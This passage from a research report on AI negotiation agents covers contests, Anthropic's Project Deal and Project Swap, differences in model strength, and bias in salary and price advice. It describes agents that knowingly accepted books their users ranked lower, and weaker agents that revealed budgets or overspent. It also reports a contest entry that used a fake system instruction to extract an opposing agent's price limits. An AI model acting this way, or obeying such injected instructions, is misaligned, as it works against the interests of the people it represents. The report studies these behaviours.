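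The judges considered the price, how much the two agents gained together, how quickly they finished and what impression each agent made on the other. Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. They then examined how these ratings and a measure of dominance related to the results.

Warm agents reached agreement more often in all the settings, and they also earned more points for themselves in the rental and job negotiations. But counting only negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less than others, and dominant agents claimed more.

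The two findings are consistent because an agent's average gain depends on how often it closes a deal as well as on its share of the surplus. Suppose a harsh agent wins 60% of a $4,000 surplus but reaches a deal in only 60% of its negotiations, while a warm one wins 45% and reaches a deal in 90%. The harsh agent averages $1,440 per negotiation and the warm one $1,620.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", which had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it. Another entry, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport like a therapist and then use everything it learned to get as much value as possible. It reached deals, won a good share of the gains and left the other side with a favourable impression.

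Harshness may work better against people in a weak position. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if treated badly. If so, a ruthless seller agent would lose customers who can go to another dealer and gain the most from those who can't.

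The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied on preparation. Before each negotiation, its instructions had the model work out its aims, how much each issue mattered, its walk-away price and what the other side probably wanted. It kept this analysis hidden from its opponent. Negotiation teachers have recommended such preparation for decades, but people seldom have time to do all of it.

Another successful entry, "Inject+Voss", used a trick that works only on machines. It sent the other agent a message that looked like an official system instruction, asking it to list its offers from first to last and promising to keep the answers private. When an agent complied, its list showed roughly the worst price it would accept, and Inject+Voss pressed for that price. Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left.

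Both entries gave an advantage to authors who knew how language models work, but that advantage may not last. Many newer models reason before they answer without being told to, which gives every user part of what NegoMate's author had to write. Developers can also train models to resist false instructions, which would protect people who have never heard of the trick. Warmth is even easier to copy. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes setting an agent's warmth and dominance directly and holding them steady across negotiations, so users would not have to find the right words.

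It is also uncertain how far the findings on style extend to negotiations that involve people. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, human and AI opponents gave broadly similar ratings of their negotiations. But *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) found that personality traits dominated the results of simulated hiring negotiations and had much weaker effects in its study with real users. The MIT contest also does not show how ordinary car buyers would do, because only 4% of entrants reported no experience with AI and nearly a third had considerable or extensive experience of negotiating.

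### Why AI help evens out other work

Studies of AI at work have often found that the weakest workers gain most, the opposite of what happened in the Camry market. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose company introduced a tool that suggested replies. With the tool, they solved about 14% more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled workers improved by about a third, while the most skilled hardly improved at all. When Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals ChatGPT for short writing tasks, the gap between good and poor performers also shrank.

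Where the expertise came from may explain the contrast. In customer support, the tool had learned from conversations that included those of the best workers, and it passed their methods on to beginners, who only had to recognise a good reply. In the Camry market, the participants supplied the strategy and the model carried it out, so a beginner with a poor plan got an agent that followed it.

A support worker also sees each suggestion before the customer does and can reject it, while a playbook's author has to anticipate a whole negotiation and can't step in when it goes wrong. Simulations help only if the author notices what needs to change.

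Bargaining is also a contest, which makes outcomes sensitive to small differences. If two writers both produce better reports, both can benefit. If a buyer and a seller both bargain better over the same $4,000, one can gain only what the other loses. As a simple model, let q stand for how well each side bargains:

buyer's share = ½ + k × (q of the buyer − q of the seller)

The number k measures how strongly a difference in bargaining quality affects the price. A norm of splitting the difference keeps k low, because the better negotiator does not push for more. Suppose AI reduces the spread in bargaining quality by a quarter, but agents ignore the norm and k rises by half. The spread in shares then becomes 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 times what it was. Agents could therefore make prices less equal even while narrowing the gap in bargaining quality.

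### Who should write the instructions

Better models did not seem to make up for poor instructions in the Camry market. Imas reports in his slides that trying them made "not much of a difference". The study came out in December 2025, so its models are at least a year old, and current ones may depend less on who writes their instructions. An agent that negotiates as well as GPT-5 did in the tests by Zhu and colleagues may do best with only a few facts about its user.

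A more promising solution is to stop asking users to write a strategy. Andrey Fradkin, a co-author of *The Coasean Singularity*, suggested this to Imas in the Empiricrafting interview, saying he expects personal assistants to pass negotiations to specialist bargaining agents, which would make the user's wording less important. Imas agreed. He described the experiment as an "existence proof" meant to show designers a danger they could avoid, not a forecast of how unequal a real market of agents will be.

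There is already some evidence for this from Anthropic's Project Deal, where the agents' instructions came from interviews. Differences in those instructions barely affected the results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. An interviewer can also catch some specification errors by asking, for instance, whether a seller would really refuse $19,500 if the only alternative were a trade-in at $18,000.

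If an agent simply records the lowest price a seller names, a seller who underestimates the car's value will sell it for too little, however well the agent negotiates. The agent could avoid this by looking up recent sales of similar cars before asking the seller for a limit, as Hired.com did when it showed candidates a typical salary before asking what salary they wanted.

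## An office market where some people had a weaker model

In the Camry market, every agent ran on the same model, so participants could gain an advantage only through what they wrote. In December 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment called Project Deal, in which people in its San Francisco office traded real belongings through AI agents. Anthropic randomly assigned some people a weaker model and measured the model gap, which is the difference in outcome between people represented by stronger and weaker models.

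### Four copies of one market

All 69 participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each of them a gift card for $100 plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent. The agents' instructions came from interviews in which participants asked for different bargaining styles. One participant wanted to come across as nice and "not a haggler". Another asked his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Rowan wanted an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

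The agents traded for a week on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software called on them in random order, and each could list an item, bid for someone else's or close a deal. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. (One agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned.)

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants did not know how the copies differed or which one was real until the end. The real one was an all-Opus market, so nobody lost actual money by having Haiku.

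In an ordinary market, people who pay for a better model may also be richer or own things that are easier to sell. Assigning models at random removes such differences on average. Many participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results with each model.

### What the weaker model cost

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
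|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.1% |
| Likelihood that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 5.7% |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 3.0% |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 37.8% |

The differences in deals and prices are statistically significant at the 5% level, but those in the likelihood of a sale and in satisfaction are not.

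The two price estimates come from an equation fitted to all 782 deals in the four markets:

price = item + run + 2.68 × (seller has Opus) − 2.45 × (buyer has Opus) + ε

The first term is a fixed effect for each item, so the equation compares prices for the same item. Only the 161 items that sold at least twice contribute to the estimate. The second term allows for price differences between copies of the market.

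A difference of $2.50 is large when the median price is $12. In the real market, the average participant bought or sold about five times, so at these rates Haiku would have cost that person about $14, not counting the deals it missed. But if buyer and seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, their effects on the price nearly cancel, and it rises by only 23 cents. So the stronger model affects prices almost entirely when only one side has it.

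In the most striking example, the same person sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and for $38 with a Haiku agent. The Opus agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55 because the bicycle needed repairs, and they settled in the middle. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when an Opus agent asked for $60 and several agents bid for it. A Haiku agent asked for $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. These are extreme cases, since the price difference for the bicycle was ten times the average difference.

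Another of Anthropic's comparisons makes the gap look larger than it was. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both were Opus. But these averages cover different goods. In the same-item estimate, the buyer's model accounts for only $2.45 of the $5.55 difference, so the rest probably comes from what people bought.

Even the same-item estimates may reflect more than haggling. The models were assigned at random, but the agents chose whom to deal with, and an Opus agent may have been better at finding an eager buyer. That would still benefit the user, but it would matter less where there is only one possible buyer.

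The participants were also unusual because they worked at an AI company, chose to take part and traded with colleagues. Anthropic had not tried to make the market competitive. It sells access to both models, so it benefits if people think a better model gets them better deals.

### A loss that people did not notice

After trading ended, participants saw their results from all four markets and rated the fairness of the deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that the deal favoured neither side. People with Haiku agents had received worse prices than people with Opus agents but rated their deals about as fair, with an average of 4.06 compared with 4.05.

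Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. This difference is not statistically significant, which would have required at least 20 people to prefer Opus. The sample is too small to distinguish no preference from a moderate preference for Opus.

The equal fairness ratings aren't surprising. Someone who gets $38 for a broken bicycle has little reason to complain unless they consider how much more the buyer might have paid. Participants could have compared prices across the four markets, but a few dollars may have mattered less to them than getting something they wanted. In an ordinary market they would see only one result, so they would need something like the hospitals' price database to notice the loss.

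### Unequal agents in simulated shops

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues had already measured how differences between models affected bargaining outcomes in simulated shopping. They tested every buyer-seller pairing of nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1, all now well out of date. The agents bargained over cars, electronics and real estate. The retail prices were real, and another model estimated the wholesale costs.

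When the seller's agent ran on DeepSeek-R1, a buyer's agent running on DeepSeek-R1 got an average discount of 6.1%, and one running on GPT-3.5 got 3.0%. The GPT-3.5 buyer paid 2.1% more in total. Sellers lost more from having a weak model. When the buyer's agent ran on DeepSeek-R1, a seller's agent running on GPT-3.5 sold for 14.1% less than one running on DeepSeek-R1.

These are percentages of the price, and the losses are larger as a share of the surplus. Suppose a dealer paid $18,000 for a car and a strong agent would sell it for $22,000. A price 14.1% lower is about $18,900, which cuts the dealer's profit from $4,000 to about $900. A buyer who pays 2.1% more loses about $460 of the $4,000 surplus. The comparison covers only 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing, and the average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive property largely determines its dollar figures.

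The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's in the wider set of tests. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. In Project Deal, by contrast, Opus was worth about as much to buyers as to sellers.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the buyer's budget, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. An agent with the lowest budget should have walked away. But across all budgets, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to exceed their budget in 11.8% of cases. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-3.5 and 2.2% for GPT-4.1. No agent exceeded a budget at or above the retail price, so this risk falls on people with little to spend.

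Buyer agents gave in more readily when their users had large budgets, and the average discount was up to nine percentage points smaller than with low budgets. Some weaker models told the seller the buyer's budget when asked. The seller then raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer agent sometimes paid more than the retail price. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never did this.

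An agent that can see its user's bank balance might therefore get worse prices for richer users, which would partly offset the advantage of affording a better model. Users could avoid this by setting the agent's target price from what others have paid and giving their budget only as a final limit.

### Fewer mistakes, but still a gap

*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu, shows what changed with later models. It covers 9,840 negotiations between agents running on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is likely to be about 80 units or about 40. Both agents have instructions to reject any deal that would lose them money.

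Newer models largely avoid loss-making deals. GPT-4o-mini was party to one in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, but the average was 0.6% for the three mid-tier models and zero for the three flagships, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

In the shopping tests, GPT-4o-mini had kept to its budget better than any other model. It probably did worse in the supply-chain game because the buyer there had to calculate what a contract was worth, whereas a shopping agent could simply compare the price with its budget. In most of the loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. A weaker agent may therefore be safe with a fixed limit but not with a decision such as how much stock to order.

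The model gap remained even among models that rarely made such mistakes. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini:

| Buyer's share of the surplus | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

The stronger model did better in both roles, but the size of the gain depended on the opponent. A buyer facing a GPT-5.2 seller gained only 2.7 percentage points by upgrading from GPT-5-mini, while a seller facing a GPT-5.2 buyer gained 14.4 points from the same upgrade. If businesses already use strong seller agents, consumers may gain less than they expect from paying for a better buyer agent, as the older shopping tests also suggest.

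The stronger model seems to have earned more partly by holding out. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, the negotiation took 2.46 rounds on average and the seller earned $931. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, it took 2.03 rounds and the seller earned $680.

A model's maker mattered about as much as its strength. When flagship models from different companies negotiated, Gemini 3 Pro won 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. Qwen often priced by adding a margin to its own cost, while Gemini opened by claiming most of the surplus. People who choose an agent by its general reputation could therefore end up with a poor negotiator.

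### Does progress close the gap?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested more than 30 models to see whether the advantage grows with a model's general ability. They measured ability by ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They also needed a way to distinguish a good deal from an exploitative one, since a stronger agent could earn more just by finding a deal that benefits both sides.

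Zhang and colleagues therefore compared each result with a fair division. They used Nash's bargaining solution for dividing items and negotiating treaties. For shared budgets, they used a rule under which each participant pays in proportion to how much they value the project. Suppose a project costs $90 and is worth twice as much to one agent as to the other. Under this rule, the first should pay $60 and the second $30. If the first pays only $40, leaving the second to pay $50, it has exploited the second, even if both are better off than they would be without the project.

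Stronger agents took more than their fair share, and play changed from fair to exploitative within the range of ability covered by the best models of the time. So we shouldn't expect agents to become fairer to weaker opponents simply because models improve. The size of the problem depends on the game. In the conference paper, differences in ability affected outcomes less in treaty negotiations than in the other two games, although in an earlier version some of the strongest signs of exploitation came from treaty negotiations.

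Zhang and colleagues found that results no longer rose steadily with a model's ability when the two sides' interests conflicted strongly. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help either. Liang and Xu found that more reasoning made GPT-5.2 reach agreement sooner but did not change how it divided the surplus. A user who pays for more reasoning may therefore get a faster deal at the same price.

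More recent models still differ considerably in how well they bargain. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated online business for a year and haggle with suppliers. An agent would score 0.50 by accepting every opening quote and 1 by bargaining every price down to the supplier's cost. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 lowest at 0.596, so the best model improved on the opening quotes by about three times as much as the worst.

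These differences came from prices, because only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. The supplier's behaviour affected the average score much less than the choice of model did, but some models moved by as many as 13 places in the ranking when they faced a different type of supplier. *SidConArena* (2026), which tests models in a trading game, similarly found that stronger models generally earned more when they played copies of themselves, but a high score in those games did not guarantee success against other models.

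### Why the Camry market gave a different answer

Users' preferred bargaining style seemed to matter little in Project Deal, whereas outcomes in the Camry market depended heavily on who had written an agent's instructions. Claude read the interview transcripts and classified each participant by whether they had asked for aggressive bargaining. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found an advantage of about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who asked for it paid 56 cents more than others, which could also be chance. Anthropic acknowledges that these results are somewhat in tension with those of Imas, Lee and Misra.

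Some of the conflict comes from imprecise estimates. Project Deal could compare the same person with two models, but each person had only one set of instructions, which wasn't randomly assigned. Judging from the reported probabilities, aggressive instructions could have lowered a buyer's price by as much as about $3.30 or raised it by as much as about $4.50. That range includes the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus. Project Deal therefore gives good evidence that the model mattered, but only weak evidence that instructions mattered less.

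The two experiments also differed in other ways:

| | Project Deal | Camry market |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the instructions | Anthropic, from an interview by Claude | The participants, who could rehearse |
| Which differences in instructions the researchers measured | Whether the user asked for aggressive bargaining | Everything that differed between authors |
| Models | Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | The same model for everyone |
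| What the agents bargained over | Real belongings, at a median price of $12 | An imaginary car, with $4,000 to divide |
| What participants could gain | The goods and the money | A bonus of a few dollars |

**The difference between the models.** When everyone has the same model, it can't explain any of the differences in their results. Suppose a fraction h of people have a weaker model that costs them an amount g per deal, and that differences in instructions produce a standard deviation of σ. If the two are unrelated, the model's share of the systematic variation is

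h(1 − h)g² / [h(1 − h)g² + σ²]

Suppose σ is $500. If half the people have a model that costs them $1,000 per car, the model accounts for half of the variation. If it costs them $300, it accounts for 8%, and if everyone has the same model, it accounts for none. The instructions have the same effect in all three cases. This follows from arithmetic, so the 73% that eLLMo attributes to the people who wrote the Camry playbooks can't show whether instructions generally matter more than models.

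Imas reported that better models made little difference in the Camry market. Based on Project Deal, we would expect this result if he gave every agent the better model at once, because the advantages to buyers and sellers nearly cancel.

In Project Deal, sellers who gave their agents higher asking prices got more money, while telling the agents to bargain aggressively added little. A Camry playbook could contain an opening offer, a schedule of concessions and a final limit as well as a tone. Both results would make sense if an agent's numbers affect the price more than its tone does.

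Results from Liang and Xu's supply-chain game support this. They gave each agent a patience value, as in Rubinstein's model. With a value of 0.9, a deal lost 10% of its worth each round, and with 0.4 it lost 60%. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini negotiated, buyers won about 67% of the surplus when they were the more patient side and 26% when the seller was. That gap of about 40 percentage points was more than twice the 17-point gap between the two models.

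An instruction therefore mattered more than the model in this game, but that instruction changed the agent's goal. Each agent also knew how patient the other was, whereas a car dealer does not know how patient a buyer's agent is. Patience, model tier and the other factors in the design together explained only about 15% of the variation in how agents divided the surplus.

Liang and Xu also ran the game without conversation, so that agents could exchange only numerical offers. The differences between the companies' models largely remained, and five of the nine models divided the surplus about as before. But the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when two GPT-5-mini agents negotiated, while the split shifted in the seller's favour for two of Google's models. A rule that agents may exchange only numbers would therefore not reliably protect either side.

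*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) suggests why numbers carry so much weight. Agents often worked out early what the other side wanted but did not use this to trade concessions, and opening offers influenced the outcome more than any longer plan. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one agent held a sum of money and another asked for part of it. Rewriting the request did not meaningfully change how much the first agent gave. But the requesting agent could not offer evidence or make binding commitments, whereas a buyer who can show a rival quote has another way to persuade the seller.

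The MIT competition seems to contradict this, because warm agents did better in some negotiations. But much of their advantage came from closing more deals. In *E-Commerce Bench*, every model closed at least 96% of the negotiations it completed with honest suppliers, so warmth could do little to raise that rate. This may explain the different results, though the studies also used different models and tasks. A direct test would keep the numbers in each Camry playbook and swap only the tone.

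Claude's interviews may also have made people's instructions more alike. Someone who would have written poor instructions only had to answer questions, and the model supplied the bargaining strategy. This is plausible but untested, because Project Deal had no group of participants who wrote their own instructions.

In a later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. Because the researchers changed the instructions deliberately, the result can't be due to differences between people who ask for aggressive bargaining and people who don't. But the instructions they tested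 may differ less than those that hundreds of people would write for themselves.

Agents told to be tough and unsentimental still did slightly better, according to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one in the Financial Times. Some more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their users ranked lower so that every agent could get one. This would make outcomes more equal, but it would leave some users worse off, possibly without their agreement.

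Project Swap also found that agents often misjudged what their users wanted, which better bargaining would not fix. Participants ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their users. That also explains how a capable negotiator could buy someone the same snowboard he already owned. An interview may therefore reduce differences in bargaining strategy while creating new ones between people who describe their wishes well and people who don't.

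The two markets had different stakes. A tough strategy can gain more when there is $4,000 to divide than when a plush toy costs a few dollars. Colleagues may also have told their agents to be pleasant because they would see the other party at work. But participants in the Camry market could earn only a few dollars themselves, while those in the office kept what their agents bought. Liang and Xu doubled the retail price in some negotiations and their main findings held, though this tests only how agents react to larger sums. People might write much more careful instructions when selling their own car, but neither experiment tested this by varying the stakes.

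The effect of an instruction can also depend on the model. Liang and Xu compared agents whose patience value matched how much their principal really lost from delay with agents given a lower or higher value. When delay caused only small losses, seller agents on all nine models did best on average with the matching value. Buyer agents on five of the nine did better with a lower value, which represented their principals as less patient than they really were. Advice that works for one user's agent could therefore cost another user money, and someone who switches to a new model may have to test their instructions again.

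## AI advice that changes with the user's name or gender

The same model could bargain less firmly for some users than for others because of who they are. Language models can reproduce stereotypes from the human writing they are trained on, and a name is often enough to suggest a person's gender or ethnicity. This unequal treatment would be harder to notice and fix than bad deals caused by a weak model, which a user can replace with a stronger one.

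Researchers test for this with audits, as Ayres and Siegelman did with human testers at Chicago car dealers. They send a model a question, such as what salary to ask for, many times and change only a name or a stated gender. Replies vary by chance, so they compare averages. Researchers can keep everything else identical, which nobody could guarantee with human testers. The method is also cheap. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) reports sending 395,200 questions for $107.60.

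However, a name can suggest more than one thing. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) give the example of María Quispe, which suggests both ethnicity and social class. They also point out that most audits test how a model treats someone the user asks about, not how it treats the user. In a negotiation, a biased agent could harm the other party by offering less to Black sellers, or harm the user it represents by asking for less when that user is Black.

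### When the name belongs to the other party

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 questions such as how much to offer someone for a used bicycle. They used 40 names, ten each that Americans strongly associate with white men, white women, Black men and Black women. The questions, which also covered job offers, elections, chess and sports, came in 42 versions. The researchers collected 100 replies for each combination of name and version, or 168,000 in all.

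In the purchase questions, the user is the buyer and the name belongs to the seller. These are the average opening offers that GPT-4 suggested:

| What the buyer told GPT-4 | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bicycle, no details | $226 | $81 | $86 | $61 |
| Its make, model and year | $351 | $332 | $340 | $336 |
| Also its guide value, $500 | $396 | $394 | $394 | $393 |
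| A car, no details | $19,165 | $18,270 | $16,375 | $16,444 |
| Its make, model and year | $8,408 | $7,990 | $8,149 | $8,202 |
| Also its guide value, $15,000 | $12,475 | $12,447 | $12,258 | $12,372 |
| A house, no details | $360,700 | $336,275 | $383,590 | $319,690 |
| Its size, age and city | $296,336 | $308,720 | $270,735 | $280,685 |
| Also its estimated value, $500,000 | $449,750 | $449,600 | $449,375 | $449,450 |

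When GPT-4 had no details about the bicycle, its prices for white male and Black female sellers differed by $165, but those prices also depended on assumptions about what kind of bicycle each person was selling. The difference fell to $15 when the prompt included the make, model and year.

Adding details to the prompt did not always reduce the gaps. When the prompt included a house's size and city, GPT-4 suggested offering Black sellers about 9% less than white sellers. Some replies explicitly assumed that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Only a numerical reference reliably narrowed the gaps. Including a guide value for the car reduced the largest difference between groups from $2,790 to $217.

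Across all the questions except those on sports, names associated with Black women got the worst results on average. Salinas and colleagues found similar patterns in five other models.

In the hiring questions, the user is an employer and the name belongs to the candidate. Without further details, GPT-4 suggested an opening salary of $83,218 for lawyers with men's names and $79,580 for lawyers with women's names. When the prompt also included the candidate's salary of $128,000 in a previous job, GPT-4 suggested about $600 more for women. Including the previous salary removes the effect of the name, but it doesn't correct for any earlier underpayment.

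A buyer's agent that behaved like GPT-4 in this audit would save its user money by offering less to sellers with Black names. Bidders on eBay similarly paid less for baseball cards when the photo showed them in a dark-skinned hand. A seller's agent could counter this by leaving out the seller's name and quoting a market value early.

Later name audits disagree about which groups are disadvantaged. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a 750,000-prompt audit in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names. It also describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who fixed their analysis in advance and covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking the model to rate applicants rather than rank them affected the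 results about as much as the names did. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, October 2026) reports that six models that can run on a user's own computer tended to favour white names and less stereotypically male names in a fill-in-the-blank task that involved no prices.

### When the gender is the user's own

Geiger and colleagues asked four versions of ChatGPT what opening salary a new graduate should propose for a job at Google. When the question came from the graduate, all four versions suggested about $1,000, or 1%, more for someone with the pronouns "he/him" than for someone with "she/her".

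Other details had larger effects. The newest version suggested over $20,000 more on average than the oldest, so the choice of version mattered much more than the graduate's pronouns. Three of the four versions also suggested more for graduates of Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter novels, than for those who named no university. Averaged over all four versions, the difference was $1,397.

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked four models what salary to request in Denver, after the user stated a sex, an ethnicity or a migrant status. They collected 30 replies per combination from each model, for junior and senior jobs in five fields. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. The models often advised women to request less than men, and mostly advised refugees to request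 less than expatriates.

The gaps grew when the researchers combined traits. A "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher suggestions than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. But the researchers built these two characters from the traits with the highest and lowest averages, so the result is an extreme case.

The largest recent study is *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026). In its first part, candidates aged 35 or 45 stated their gender and asked for advice on negotiating a management or consulting job. Across 6,000 replies, the suggested salary was $2,408 higher for men.

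The second part used 80,000 queries to four models and signalled gender only through the candidate's first name and pronouns. All the names were typically white. Every model suggested more for men, but the gap was $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B. The average gap was $5,820, though this depends heavily on how much weight each model gets. All four models now have stronger successors, and the gap varies too much between models for us to predict it for those.

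A single user could hardly notice the pattern. Even the model with the clearest difference would give a randomly chosen man a higher figure than a randomly chosen woman only about 65% of the time, according to a rough calculation from the standardised gaps.

The models also advised women and men to prioritise different terms. When they ranked 25 terms of employment, the odds of a higher rank for remote work were 2.3 times as great for women as for men, while the odds for stock options were about 40% lower. The terms they favoured for women were mostly those that 500 American adults associated with caregivers. A woman who follows this advice might negotiate good working hours but never ask for stock options.

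### What an agent can infer or remember

A user's gender or ethnicity can affect the advice even if the user doesn't state it. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same salary questions to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The questions stated the job, education and experience, so any difference between groups had to come from the earlier conversation.

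The two models tested, Llama3 and Qwen3, both suggested lower starting salaries to users who were not white, and older users also got lower figures. Llama3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men. The largest average difference by gender or ethnicity was just over $400, far less than most of the gaps that Born and colleagues found using names. Some users had mentioned their identity in the conversation, so the models did not always have to infer it from style.

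The evidence on dialect does not yet cover prices. Kearney and colleagues cite research in which models proposed harsher sentences for defendants who wrote in African American English. They also cite a study of university and housing recommendations that found no significant difference. Changing the language does seem to affect bargaining. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), agents agreed on lower prices in Korean than in English, although the researchers could not give a margin of error for one of the two models.

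Many assistants now store information about their users between conversations. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT saves details when a user asks it to or when it identifies them as potentially useful. Sorokovikova and colleagues worry about this because few people would mention their sex, ethnicity and migrant status in one question about pay, but an assistant with a memory may already have stored all three. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a user profile to a model's memory significantly changed the results of 11 of 15 models, mostly for the worse, on emotional reasoning tests that involved no bargaining.

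Research cited by Abeliuk and colleagues offers some evidence against the strongest version of this worry. In that research, models struggled to infer people's backgrounds from realistic chat histories. This may explain why Kearney and colleagues found such small gaps when they used real conversations. But a model would not need to infer a user's gender if it had a stored note that she is a woman.

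### From lower advice to a worse price

An agent that predicts worse outcomes for some users could cost them money by opening lower or settling sooner. Suppose it opens at $20,500 when selling a car for a woman, but at $21,500 when selling the same car for a man. If the buyer offers $19,000 in both cases and they split the difference, the woman gets $19,750 and the man gets $20,250. The $1,000 gap in opening price becomes a $500 gap in final price.

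Several studies support parts of this chain. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), agents that made more ambitious opening offers tended to earn more, with a typical correlation of 0.39. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), AI buyers generally paid more for a camera when the seller opened at $550 than at $520. An agent's assigned character also affected results in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), where competitive or cunning sellers got high prices from cooperative buyers, while cooperative sellers did badly against aggressive buyers. If a woman's name makes her agent more accommodating, we should expect her to get worse deals.

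But none of these studies had agents negotiate for principals who differed only in name or gender and then compared the prices. The closest evidence is eLLMo's finding that, in the Camry market, seller agents did better, not worse, when women had written their instructions. Those agents had only the text of the instructions, whereas a personal assistant may have years of stored conversations.

When the AI only advises, the result also depends on whether people follow the advice, which Born and colleagues did not test. On Hired.com, a 1% higher salary request raised employers' bids by about 0.9%, so if people follow the advice, nearly all of any gap in the salaries it recommends could carry over to their pay. There is no sign that women are more likely than men to ignore an AI's suggestions. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), 93.0% of men and 91.8% of women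 accepted a settlement proposed by an AI, though with only 144 people the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Advice that favours men could still narrow the gender gap, because women already ask for less without it. Let G be the gap between what men and women would ask for on their own, D the gap in the advice, and w the weight people give to the advice. Then

gap in requests = w × D + (1 − w) × G

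Among people with similar résumés on Hired.com, G was $3,830 before the site suggested a figure. The jobs and years differ from those in the study by Born and colleagues, so combining the two gives only a rough illustration:

| Gap in the advice (D) | Gap in requests if people go halfway towards the advice | If they follow it fully |
|---|---|---|
| None, as with a shared median | $1,915 | $0 |
| $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) | $2,712 | $1,594 |
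| $5,820 (average of four models) | $4,825 | $5,820 |
| $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | $9,873 | $15,915 |

On these figures, Llama's advice would narrow the gap and Claude's would make it much wider. An agent that sets the number itself has the same effect as a user who follows the advice fully, so the request would reflect all of the model's bias.

### Could lower advice be realistic?

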